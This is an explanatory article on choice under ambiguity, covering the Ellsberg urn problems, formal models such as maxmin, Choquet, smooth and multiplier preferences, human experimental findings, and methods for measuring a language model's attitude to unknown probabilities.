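# How AI systems choose when probabilities are unknown: ambiguity compared with known risk

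## Known risk, ambiguity and the Ellsberg problems

Decision theorists distinguish risky choices from ambiguous ones. A choice is risky when the agent knows the probability of each possible outcome. It is ambiguous when the agent knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, or knows them only within limits. People often treat the two kinds of choice differently, and so may AI systems, which now give advice and take actions in both.

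The usual example, which a researcher can put to a language model, has two urns. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. The model chooses which urn a ball will be drawn from and wins $100 if the ball is red. The researcher then asks again with black as the winning colour. Strictly preferring urn A both times is ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over matching bets with unknown ones that no single probability estimate can explain. An agent can have ambiguity aversion without risk aversion, or the reverse. Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with known probabilities and the same expected value.

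A language model's "attitude" here means a pattern in its choices. A model that consistently favours urn A is ambiguity-averse in this sense, whether or not it feels unease or anything else.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A language model that advises on a bet on a fair die is dealing with risk. So is a payment filter whose operator has counted, over millions of transactions, how often each kind of alert turns out to be fraud, at least while fraudsters keep to their old habits. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, faces ambiguity when it must choose between an old library that fails in a known share of installations and one released last week. The agent can list what may happen with the new library (it works, or it breaks the program) but has no record from which to work out how often each outcome occurs.

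In a further case, deep uncertainty, nobody can list all the outcomes. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool trained on hiking data recommends the left path because it is shorter. But the left path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips and injures their head. The tool is right about the length, but the hiker's decision also depends on shelter, the options of waiting or turning back, and hazards nobody had listed. Benk and Sokol call a probability ambiguous when it is unknown but knowable in principle, and they reserve the word "uncertainty" on its own for cases like the hiker's.

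Many writers trace the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, follow the historical work of LeRoy and Singell in reading Knight more narrowly. On this reading, risk covered chances that someone could deduce, as with dice, or count from past frequencies. Uncertainty covered everything else, but Knight thought people would still estimate a probability and act on it as they would on any other. "Knightian uncertainty" now suggests nearly the opposite, that people might have no such estimate. That idea came from John Maynard Keynes, also in 1921. Keynes held that when we set out for a walk, rain is sometimes neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely.

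### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet on red from urn A has a ½ chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. If an agent's utility for money is the square root of the dollar amount, the bet's expected utility is ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25. The agent would therefore sell the bet for anything above $25, even though it pays $50 on average. This is risk aversion, and in expected utility theory it arises entirely because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

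With urn B there are no given probabilities to put into the average. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. In subjective expected utility (SEU), the agent supplies a probability P of its own for every event E and ranks each option by

P(E₁)·U(x₁) + P(E₂)·U(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)·U(xₙ),

where U(x₁) is the utility of what the option yields if E₁ happens, and so on. Savage did not simply assume these probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising this sum, with exactly one set of probabilities that fits.

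Two of the axioms matter here. The first, the sure-thing principle, says that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a train and a coach, and both companies cancel if it snows. If both would give the same refund, the size of that refund should not affect which one the traveller books. The second axiom says that which event an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. This lets an observer infer an agent's beliefs from its bets. If an agent would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for the same $100 prize, it treats rain as more probable.

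### The three-colour problem

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for choices in which reasonable people would not behave like this. The better known of the two urn problems in his *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) uses a single urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

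| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

The agent chooses between the bet on red and the bet on black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The typical answers are red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Suppose an SEU agent gave those answers. Set the utility of $100 at 1 and that of $0 at 0, so that the expected utility of a bet is just the probability of winning it. Then:

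- Preferring red to black means P(R) > P(B).
- Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means P(B) + P(Y) > P(R) + P(Y). Taking P(Y) from both sides leaves P(B) > P(R).

No probabilities satisfy both lines. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in what a yellow ball pays, which is nothing on either bet in the first pair and $100 on either bet in the second. This shared payment reverses the preference because it changes which bet is ambiguous. Adding yellow to black turns an unknown number of winning balls, between 0 and 60, into exactly 60, while adding yellow to red turns a known 30 into an unknown number between 30 and 90.

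The two-urn problem works the same way. Strictly preferring urn A to bet on red implies a probability below ½ for red from urn B, and strictly preferring it to bet on black implies the same for black. These two probabilities add up to less than 1, even though every ball in urn B is either red or black.

Both answers are necessary for the argument. Someone who prefers red to black in the three-colour urn may suspect that it holds fewer black balls than red, a belief that SEU can accommodate. That person should then take "red or yellow" in the second pair. An agent that is indifferent within both pairs is ambiguity-neutral. An expected-utility maximiser that thinks black and yellow equally likely would be indifferent in this way. An agent that gives the reverse of the typical answers is ambiguity-seeking.

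Risk aversion cannot produce the pattern. Every bet pays either $100 or $0, so the shape of the utility curve between those amounts doesn't matter. The square-root agent above and an agent that values every dollar equally both rank the four bets by the probability of winning. Preferring a sure $40 to a bet on urn A is evidence of risk aversion, but it doesn't show how an agent would treat urn B. Some people violate expected utility theory even when they know all the odds, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Machina and Siniscalchi note that even these people cannot show the Ellsberg pattern if they assign a single probability to each event.

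Ellsberg tried the problems on leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and Savage was among those who saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms and stood by them anyway. Ellsberg described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly. In his account, people don't expect the worst, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. Whether they are wrong to do so is still disputed.

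### What people choose

Later experiments with bets like these mostly support Ellsberg. Oechssler and Roomets reviewed 39 of them and found that a median of 59% of subjects were ambiguity-averse, a figure that *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites. The subjects were often students, but Machina and Siniscalchi list studies of business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives with the same overall result. They also describe a test in which MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls in the three-colour urn from 20% to 50%. Everyone should bet against red when there are very few red balls and on red when there are very many, so the contradictory pair of answers should appear only in between. MacCrimmon and Larsson found this pattern, with the contradictory pair most common at 33%.

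The aversion is also sizeable. A risk premium is the amount by which someone values a known gamble below its average payout, and an ambiguity premium is the further amount they take off when the odds are unknown. *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2018) cites a review by Trautmann and van de Kuilen in which the ambiguity premium averages about 14% of the expected value and the risk premium about 17%. Someone with both average premiums would pay about $41.50 for the bet on urn A and about $34.50 for the bet on urn B. However, several experimenters found much less aversion when subjects priced each bet separately than when they compared the two directly.

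All this concerns gains with moderate odds, and Ellsberg already suspected that long shots would be different. In one example, an urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours, and a second urn holds 100 balls of up to ten colours in an unknown mixture. A bet that pays only on red has a 10% chance of winning in the first urn. In the second, the chance might be lower or much higher, and Ellsberg guessed that many people would choose it. Curley and Yates later offered subjects a choice between a known 25% chance and an urn with 5 winning balls, 55 losing balls and 40 of unknown kind, where the chance of winning could be anywhere from 5% to 45%, with a midpoint of 25%. Most subjects chose the ambiguous urn, according to *Ambiguity aversion*, a literature review covering sixty years of research.

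Attitudes to ambiguity tend to reverse when people face losses instead of gains. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) used bets on stock indices and found a fourfold pattern: people avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, but sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. People seem to fear that a small chance of losing is larger than it looks, and to hope that a small chance of winning is too.

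*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) gives the cleanest comparison because it measured all four cases with one method. Each of 501 subjects was assigned to one type of bet (the experiment also included three types that mixed gains with losses). Each subject picked a personal colour before hearing the rules, which removed any reason to suspect a rigged bag. The subject then chose between a bag with a known number of winning or losing chips and a bag of 100 chips in unknown proportions. With two possible colours the neutral probability is 50%, and with ten it is 10%. The experimenters then estimated each subject's matching probability, the known chance that the subject finds as good (or, for losses, as bad) as the ambiguous bet.

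| Bet | Chose the ambiguous bag, all subjects | Median matching probability | Chose the ambiguous bag, subjects distinct from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, chance around 50% | 38.9% | 48% | 15.4% |
| Win €20, chance around 10% | 57.7% | 12% | 71.4% |
| Lose €20, chance around 50% | 47.9% | 53% | 64.7% |
| Lose €20, chance around 10% | 63.0% | 9% | 28.0% |

The top row is Ellsberg's case, and the 61% who took the known bag are close to the 59% in the review of 39 studies. Across the four types together, subjects did not lean towards or away from ambiguity. Most subjects, between 63% and 78% depending on the bet, had matching probabilities that a neutral person could have given, although some of them may have had a mild attitude that the method could not detect. The fourfold pattern is clear only among the remaining 17 to 26 subjects per bet. The evidence is weakest for unlikely losses,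 where subjects in the full sample leaned towards ambiguity, against the pattern, while those in the experiment in *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity* mostly avoided it. Kocher and colleagues also measured how the same people valued known gambles, and found no significant correlation between attitudes to risk and to ambiguity.

People vary in how they respond to ambiguity. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects repeatedly divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of ⅓, and the other two shared the remaining ⅔ in an unknown proportion, as in the three-colour urn. The average subject was mildly ambiguity-averse. But a statistical model that included an attitude to ambiguity was the better fit for 42.9% of subjects, while one that assigned fixed, equal probabilities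 to the assets was the better fit for 44.8%. So there is no single human standard for judging a language model. A language model that avoids urn B chooses as most people do in Ellsberg's original problem, but if it avoids every ambiguous bet, including long shots, it does not resemble people in general.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Given a description of two urns, it continues the passage in whatever way seems likely, perhaps as a textbook, a quiz or a story about a gambler. Developers then turn it into an assistant in several stages. They usually begin by training it to imitate demonstrations, which are sample requests paired with good answers. Next comes preference training, in which people, or another AI model working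 from written principles, compare alternative answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Some developers also train the model on a written description of the character they want it to have. Together, these methods make up alignment training. Many recent models also go through reasoning training, in which the model writes out its working before it answers and is rewarded when the final answer passes a check, typically in mathematics or programming. An attitude to ambiguity could enter at any of these stages. The base model's training text includes many accounts of human choices, people comparing answers may favour the cautious one, and a model trained to reason may work out an expected value where it would previously have answered immediately.

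## Formal models of choice with unknown probabilities

The typical answers to Ellsberg's problems contradict subjective expected utility (SEU), but they are regular enough for other formulas to reproduce them. Economists have proposed many such formulas since the 1980s, and Machina and Siniscalchi's survey covers a dozen families. The main ones differ in which SEU axiom they weaken and in what they use in place of a single probability distribution.

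A single bet is enough to compare the models below. Urn C holds 100 balls. At least 30 are red, at least 30 are black, and the other 40 could be any mixture of the two. The bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red. An agent's price for the bet is the sure amount that it finds exactly as good. We assume the agent has linear utility, so risk aversion doesn't affect its price. Each model reduces to expected utility when the agent knows the odds, so in all of them the agent prices the same bet on urn A, which holds 50 red and 50 black balls, at $50. A subjective expected utility (SEU) agent that thinks red and black are equally likely also prices the bet on urn C at $50.

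### Mixing two bets

Most of these models build on a version of Savage's theory that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In their version, an agent can mix two options by using a coin flip after the draw to determine which option's outcome it receives. The independence axiom replaces the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers option f to option g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h.

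Ambiguity aversion conflicts with independence. Suppose an agent finds the bets on red and on black from urn C equally good, and mixes each of them with the bet on black by flipping a fair coin. By independence, the two mixtures should also be equally good. Mixing black with black gives the original bet on black, but mixing red with black gives a chance of winning of exactly ½ whichever ball is drawn, because only the coin matters. The second mixture is a hedge that turns two unknown chances into a known one, so an ambiguity-averse agent prefers it to either bet.

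### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, start from a simple account of the two-urn problem. Someone who knows nothing about urn B has too little information to settle on one probability. Such a person considers several and judges each bet by the least favourable. The set of probability distributions that an agent treats as possible is its credal set, written Π below. If E_p[U(f)] is the expected utility of option f when p is the right distribution, the value of f is

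V(f) = min E_p[U(f)], taken over all p in Π.

For urn C, let Π contain every share of red from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest expected payment on red is 0.3 × $100, so the price is $30. The price of the bet on black is also $30, because the worst case for that bet is an urn with 70 red balls.

The formula also produces the typical answers to the three-colour problem. Suppose the agent treats every number of black balls from 0 to 60 as possible. Its lowest chance of winning is 1/3 on red and 0 on black, so it chooses red. In the other pair of bets, its lowest chance is 2/3 on "black or yellow" and 1/3 on "red or yellow", so it chooses "black or yellow". The agent assumes there are no black balls when it evaluates the bet on black, and 60 when it evaluates the bet on "red or yellow".

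Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with certainty-independence, which covers only mixtures with an option that pays the same whatever happens and so cannot hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms, along with some standard ones about consistent ranking, exactly when it follows the maxmin formula. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, only one closed and convex credal set fits its choices (a convex set contains every average of its members).

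As early as 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald called a similar worst-case rule reasonable for problems where no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Robust optimisation in engineering and machine learning also ranks options by their worst case.

### Alpha-maxmin

A maxmin agent ignores how good the good cases are. It would still pay only $30 if urn C could hold anything from 30 to 100 red balls. The alpha-maxmin model, which Dembo and colleagues credit to Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), takes account of the best case too:

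V(f) = α · min E_p[U(f)] + (1 − α) · max E_p[U(f)].

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case, so α = 1 gives the maxmin rule. With α = 0.75, the price of the bet on urn C is 0.75 × $30 + 0.25 × $70 = $40.

With α = 0.25, the price is $60 for this bet and for the bet on black. This agent is ambiguity-seeking and prefers either bet to a half-and-half mixture of the two, which is worth only $50. The model therefore has to drop the axiom of uncertainty aversion, but it keeps certainty-independence.

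### Choquet expected utility

David Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) models an agent that gives each event a single number, but these numbers need not add up as probabilities do. Together they form a capacity, v. An impossible event has capacity 0, a certain event has capacity 1, and if one event contains another, its capacity is at least as high. An agent facing urn C could have v(red) = 0.4 and v(black) = 0.4, which sum to less than 1 even though one of the two must happen.

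To value an option, the agent puts its outcomes in order from the best, x₁, which it receives in event E₁, to the worst, xₙ. Then

V(f) = v(E₁)·U(x₁) + [v(E₁ or E₂) − v(E₁)]·U(x₂) + … + [1 − v(E₁ or … or Eₙ₋₁)]·U(xₙ).

This sum is called a Choquet integral, after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. The weight on an outcome is the increase in capacity when its event is added to the events with better outcomes. For the bet on red, the agent gives a weight of 0.4 to $100 and 0.6 to nothing, so it prices the bet at $40.

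The weights always add up to 1, but they depend on the ranking of the outcomes. Take a ticket that pays $100 for red and $60 for black. Red has weight 0.4 and black 0.6, so the ticket is worth $76. If the ticket instead pays $60 for red and $100 for black, red has weight 0.6 and black 0.4, and the ticket is still worth $76. An SEU agent that valued the two tickets equally would pay $80 for each.

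Schmeidler weakens independence to comonotonic independence. Two options are comonotonic if there are no two events such that one option has a better outcome in the first event than in the second, while the other option has a worse one. Independence has to hold only among options that are all comonotonic with each other, since they cannot serve as hedges. The bets on red and on black are not comonotonic, so an agent may value their mixture above either bet.

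When the capacity is convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B), the Choquet and maxmin formulas agree. The credal set is then the capacity's core, the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least its capacity. But as Gilboa and Schmeidler point out, a credal set need not be the core of a convex capacity, so their model covers cases that Schmeidler's does not.

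For urn C, the core of the capacity above covers shares of red from 0.4 to 0.6, so the Choquet agent chooses just like a maxmin agent with this narrower credal set. The alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.75 does too, because its total weight on the worse colour is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. These three agents would agree about every ticket on urn C, so no experiment with that urn alone could distinguish them.

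The models can differ when there are more colours. In the experiment by Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, the median matching probability was 48% for a bet on one of two colours and 12% for a bet on one of ten. A maxmin agent that treats ten colours alike cannot have a matching probability above 10% for any of them, because the lowest probabilities of ten mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1. For a Choquet agent, the matching probability of a bet that pays one prize or nothing is the capacity of the winning event, which can be 12% if the capacity isn't convex. An alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.7 matches both medians exactly if it thinks each colour's chance lies between 45% and 55% when there are two colours, and between 9% and 19% when there are ten. The two medians came from different people, so this shows only that the model can produce both ambiguity aversion and ambiguity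 seeking.

### The smooth model

With a credal set, an agent either treats a composition of the urn as possible or leaves it out. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let it regard some compositions as likelier than others. The formula, for a finite number of candidate distributions, is

V(f) = μ(p₁)·φ(E_p₁[U(f)]) + μ(p₂)·φ(E_p₂[U(f)]) + …

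Here μ(p₁) is the agent's probability that p₁ is the right distribution, and φ is an increasing function. Suppose the agent thinks urn C is equally likely to hold 30 or 70 red balls, and φ is the square root. The bet then has a value of ½√30 + ½√70 ≈ 6.92. A sure amount y has a value of √y, so the price is the square of the bet's value, or about $47.91.

If φ is linear, the agent averages the two layers of probability into one and behaves as SEU predicts. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as it rises, the agent dislikes variation in its expected utility, just as a risk-averse agent dislikes variation in its winnings. The discount is small here because the expected utility can only be 30 or 70. If the urn were equally likely to be all red or all black, the same agent would pay $25.

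A more sharply curved φ lowers the price further. With φ(x) = −exp(−kx), the price is $48.01 for k = 0.01, $36.75 for k = 0.1 and $30.69 for k = 1. As k increases, the price approaches the maxmin price of $30, because Klibanoff and colleagues' model has maxmin as its limit when ambiguity aversion is infinite.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. First, the agent maximises expected utility when it knows the odds. Second, it maximises subjective expected utility (SEU) when it bets on which distribution is right, for example on which of several experts is the best informed. Third, it values an ordinary option the same as a bet on which distribution is right, where the payoff under each distribution is the sure amount the option would be worth if that distribution were right. Under these assumptions, the agent can violate the sure-thing principle only when it is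 unsure which distribution is right. In their example, a decision maker thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but acts more cautiously on this figure than on a 20% chance in a lottery because they consider it much less informed.

Maxmin and smooth agents also treat small bets differently. Consider a ticket on urn C that costs 45 cents and pays $1 for red. A maxmin agent values it at 30 cents and refuses both this ticket and the matching one on black. A smooth agent that has some savings and gives red an even chance on average will buy a small enough number of these tickets, because φ is almost a straight line over a short range.

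### Variational and multiplier preferences

Two macroeconomists, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, had a different problem in mind. An economic forecaster may have a model that fits the data, while many slightly different models fit nearly as well. In their multiplier preferences, the agent has a best guess q but doesn't fully trust it:

V(f) = min { E_p[U(f)] + θ·R(p‖q) }, taken over all p.

R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, the sum of p(s)·log(p(s)/q(s)) over all states s. It is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, suggests picturing an opponent, "Nature", who picks p to make the agent's option as bad as possible but faces a penalty for departing from q. A higher θ means a larger penalty for each departure and more trust in the agent's guess, q. If θ is infinite, the agent maximises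 expected utility under q.

For urn C, suppose q gives red a probability of 0.5 and θ is 100. The minimum then occurs when the probability of red is about 0.27. The expected payment there is $26.90 and the penalty adds about $11.10, so the price is about $38. This probability is lower than the smallest share of red the urn can hold, which is possible because the multiplier formula sets no hard limits and only applies a penalty that grows with distance from q.

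Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow for other penalties. Their variational preferences have the form

V(f) = min { E_p[U(f)] + c(p) },

where c is any convex function whose lowest value is zero (and which meets a mild continuity condition). If c is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside it, this is maxmin. If c is the entropy penalty for shares of red from 0.3 to 0.7 and infinite elsewhere, the agent respects the limits of urn C and pays $38.23.

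The variational model weakens certainty-independence. If an agent prefers f to g when it mixes each of them half and half with a sure $10, it must still prefer f when the sure amount is $50, but its preference may change if the proportions of the mixture change. As a result, its attitude to ambiguity can depend on the size of the stakes. A maxmin agent pays 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 on red and $300 for one worth $1,000. The multiplier agent above pays almost 50 cents for the $1 ticket but only about $69 for the $1,000 one. For the larger ticket, the sum of expected payoff and penalty is lowest when red is almost impossible, and the penalty for that is at most about $69.

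### Why the known urn needs a price too

Strzalecki uses a standard result about relative entropy to rewrite the multiplier formula without the minimum:

V(f) = −θ · log E_q[exp(−U(f)/θ)].

With linear utility and θ = 100, this is exactly the price that a risk-averse agent with U(x) = −exp(−0.01x) would pay if it gave red a probability of ½. That agent's expected utility from the bet is ½ × (−e⁻¹) + ½ × (−1) ≈ −0.684, the same as its utility for a sure $38. It is neutral to ambiguity, so it treats urn C like any other even chance. The two agents value every ticket on urn C identically, so further questions about that urn can't distinguish them. For the bet on urn A, the multiplier agent pays $50, while the risk-averse agent still pays $38.

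| Agent | Price of the bet on urn A | Price of the bet on urn C |
|---|---|---|
| SEU, linear utility, even odds | $50 | $50 |
| Smooth, φ the square root | $50 | $47.91 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | $50 | $40 |
| Choquet, capacity 0.4 | $50 | $40 |
| Multiplier, θ = 100 | $50 | $37.99 |
| Maxmin | $50 | $30 |
| SEU, U(x) = −exp(−0.01x), even odds | $37.99 | $37.99 |
| Maxmin, U(x) = −exp(−0.01x) | $37.99 | $21.03 |

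Strzalecki proposes measuring the two attitudes in just this way. If the form of the utility function is given, the price of the known bet determines the function's curvature, and the gap between the two prices then determines θ. The agent in the bottom row has both attitudes. It has the same credal set as the maxmin agent with linear utility, but its gap is $17 instead of $20, so a gap in dollars partly reflects attitude to risk. Matching probabilities avoid this problem in the maxmin model, because both agents find the bet on urn C exactly as good as a known 30% chance of $100.

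Some experiments already collect each person's valuations of bets with known and unknown probabilities. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,486 decisions in which participants stated the most they would stake on various urns. One urn held exactly five balls of each of six colours, while for another the participants knew neither the total nor the number of any colour. The stakes are only a rough measure of how much participants valued each bet, because a higher stake also improved their chance of getting to play.

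### Telling the amount of ambiguity from the attitude to it

Suppose a maxmin agent's price for the bet on urn C rises from $30 to $40 because its credal set has shrunk from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6. The agent may have learned something about the urn, or it may have become less cautious with the same information. The formula has no separate term for caution, so both changes look the same. When a researcher compares a language model's choices before and after a round of training, the same question arises of whether the model's information or its caution has changed.

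Klibanoff and colleagues describe a dilemma for the maxmin model. If an agent's credal set reflects both information and caution, nobody can vary one while holding the other fixed. If it reflects information alone, every maxmin agent has the same, most extreme attitude to ambiguity. They give the example of an employment contract in which pay depends on output. An economist may want to know how the best contract changes when the employee becomes more ambiguity-averse than the employer while both still have the same information about output. The maxmin model has no known way to represent this change by altering the employee's credal set.

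Alpha-maxmin represents information with Π and attitude with α, but choices often cannot reveal the two separately. As the three matching agents showed, α = 0.75 with a wide set can produce the same choices as α = 1 with a narrower one, and Dembo and colleagues give a similar example for their own experiment. Each number in a Choquet capacity combines information and attitude. Strzalecki describes θ in the multiplier model as both the agent's trust in its best guess and its attitude to ambiguity, and a low θ could reflect either limited evidence or a cautious agent.

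The smooth model most clearly separates ambiguity from the agent's attitude toward it. The distributions that the agent considers, with their probabilities μ, describe how much ambiguity it sees, and φ describes its attitude. If the agent with the square-root φ learns that urn C holds either 40 or 60 red balls, its price rises from $47.91 to $49.49 while φ stays the same.

This advantage is disputed. In *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) used thought experiments like Ellsberg's to argue that the model's axioms are problematic, which makes its claim to separate ambiguity from attitudes toward it doubtful. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that their model handles all three cases naturally, and in some respects better than maxmin does. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022)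 gave the model a new foundation for agents who believe that enough data would reveal the true distribution, as repeated draws from urn C would. They proved that such an agent's preferences uniquely determine the model's parameters. This gives the separation a firm basis in that case at least, although recovering the parameters requires observing many choices, not just one or two prices.

### How well the models fit individual people

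The experiment that Dembo and colleagues reanalysed collected enough choices from each subject to test some of these formulas on one person at a time. In each of 50 rounds, a computer drew new prices at random and the subject divided a budget among the three assets. Exactly one asset would pay off, and the subject knew only that the unambiguous one had a ⅓ chance. A subject who bought equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets would get the same payment from either and so faced no ambiguity.

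The experiment gave subjects no reason to favour one ambiguous asset over the other. If they treat the two alike, alpha-maxmin, maxmin and Choquet with a convex capacity all lead to the same formula:

V = ⅓·U(known) + ⅔·[α·U(lower) + (1 − α)·U(higher)],

where "known" is the payment from the asset with the known chance, and "lower" and "higher" are the smaller and larger of the other two payments. At α = ½, this is SEU with equal probabilities.

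Dembo and colleagues scored how closely each subject's 50 choices fitted a formula, without assuming any particular shape for U. A score of 1 is a perfect fit. A score of 0.95 means the choices fit once every budget shrinks by 5%, which measures the money the subject wasted by being inconsistent. Only 20 of the 154 subjects were perfectly consistent with any utility function, and none fitted SEU perfectly. The table gives the share of subjects who scored above each of three thresholds.

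| Formula | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEU with equal probabilities | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Equal probabilities, not necessarily expected utility | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Alpha formula, best α for each subject | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Better of the two formulas above, for each subject | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Any rule that treats the ambiguous assets alike and respects the known odds | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

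The alpha formula accounts for more subjects than the equal-probabilities model does at the 0.85 threshold, but fewer at the stricter thresholds. One subject, who bought nearly equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets in almost every round, scores 0.660 under SEU and 0.852 under the alpha formula. Three others whom Dembo and colleagues describe were already so close to SEU that there was almost nothing left to explain. One of them bought the cheapest asset nearly every time.

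For most subjects the best α was between 0.45 and 0.6, with a median just above ½. Average scores were lowest, at about 0.62 to 0.65, when α was close to 0 or 1. This is evidence against the idea that people consider every split of the ⅔ possible and prepare for the worst. The results are still compatible with maxmin over a narrower range of probabilities, because an agent with α = 0.55 makes the same choices as a maxmin agent who thinks each ambiguous asset has between a 30% and about a 37% chance of paying out.

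A more flexible formula always fits at least as well, so the improvements in the table could come partly from the added flexibility. To check this, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but were as consistent with equal probabilities as the real ones. Allowing more than one probability improved the real subjects' scores more than the simulated subjects' scores. The researchers also compared the results with a matching experiment in which 168 people knew that every asset had a ⅓ chance. Those people were no closer to expected utility than the subjects who faced ambiguity, but they departed from it in a different way. Most of their departure was inconsistency or a failure to take the better of two options, which none of the usual theories would explain. An attitude to ambiguity could account for the larger part of the departure in 80 of the 154 subjects who faced unknown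 odds.

The alpha formula is therefore an improvement for many people but of little use for others. Theorists have since found plausible choices that conflict with all of the models in this section. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model. Its U, φ and μ are all unobserved, and because φ applies to expected utilities, they could not test it without assuming particular shapes for φ and μ. The limits in the bottom row of the table would also apply to the smooth model, so at most 68.2% of subjects could score above 0.90 on it.

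## Telling an attitude to ambiguity from a belief, a tie or noise

A language model may choose urn A, which has 50 red and 50 black balls, over urn B, whose mixture is unknown, for reasons other than ambiguity aversion. It may believe that the winning colour is rare in urn B. It may find the two bets equally good and always break ties the same way. It may tend to pick the first option, or it may recognise Ellsberg's puzzle and repeat an answer it has read. The table shows what each kind of model would choose as a researcher varies the question. Urn A comes first in the question except in the last column.

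| Reason for choosing urn A | Red wins | Black wins | Red wins, but urn B pays $101 | Red wins, urn B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | A | A | A | A |
| Belief that red is rare in urn B | A | B | A | A |
| Fixed tie-break towards the known urn | A | A | B | A |
| Habit of picking the first option | A | A | A | B |
| Recall of the typical answer | A | A | A | A |

Aversion and recall give the same answers throughout, so telling them apart takes a different puzzle.

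### Beliefs about the colours

Asking a model to bet on each colour in turn can reveal a fixed belief about the colours, but suspicion is harder to rule out. If the researcher asks each question in a new conversation, the model may assume both times that someone has kept the winning colour out of urn B, and so choose urn A for both colours. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann had subjects pick their colour before hearing the rules. Kratochvíl and colleagues also let participants choose the winning colour in some tasks, and a team member filled the unknown part of each urn at random without knowing anyone's decisions. Researchers can describe the same procedure in a prompt to a model.

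Some models also favour particular colours. In a betting task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a Gemini model strongly favoured red boxes and a DeepSeek model avoided them about as strongly. In the standard three-colour problem, red is the colour with the known number of balls, so a model biased towards red will give the typical answer to the first pair of bets. Asking about the second pair as well would reveal this bias, as would rotating which colour has the known number.

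### Ties

An ambiguity-neutral model that assigns equal probability to red and black in urn B is indifferent between the two urns. Expected utility theory allows either choice, and the model won't necessarily take each urn half the time.

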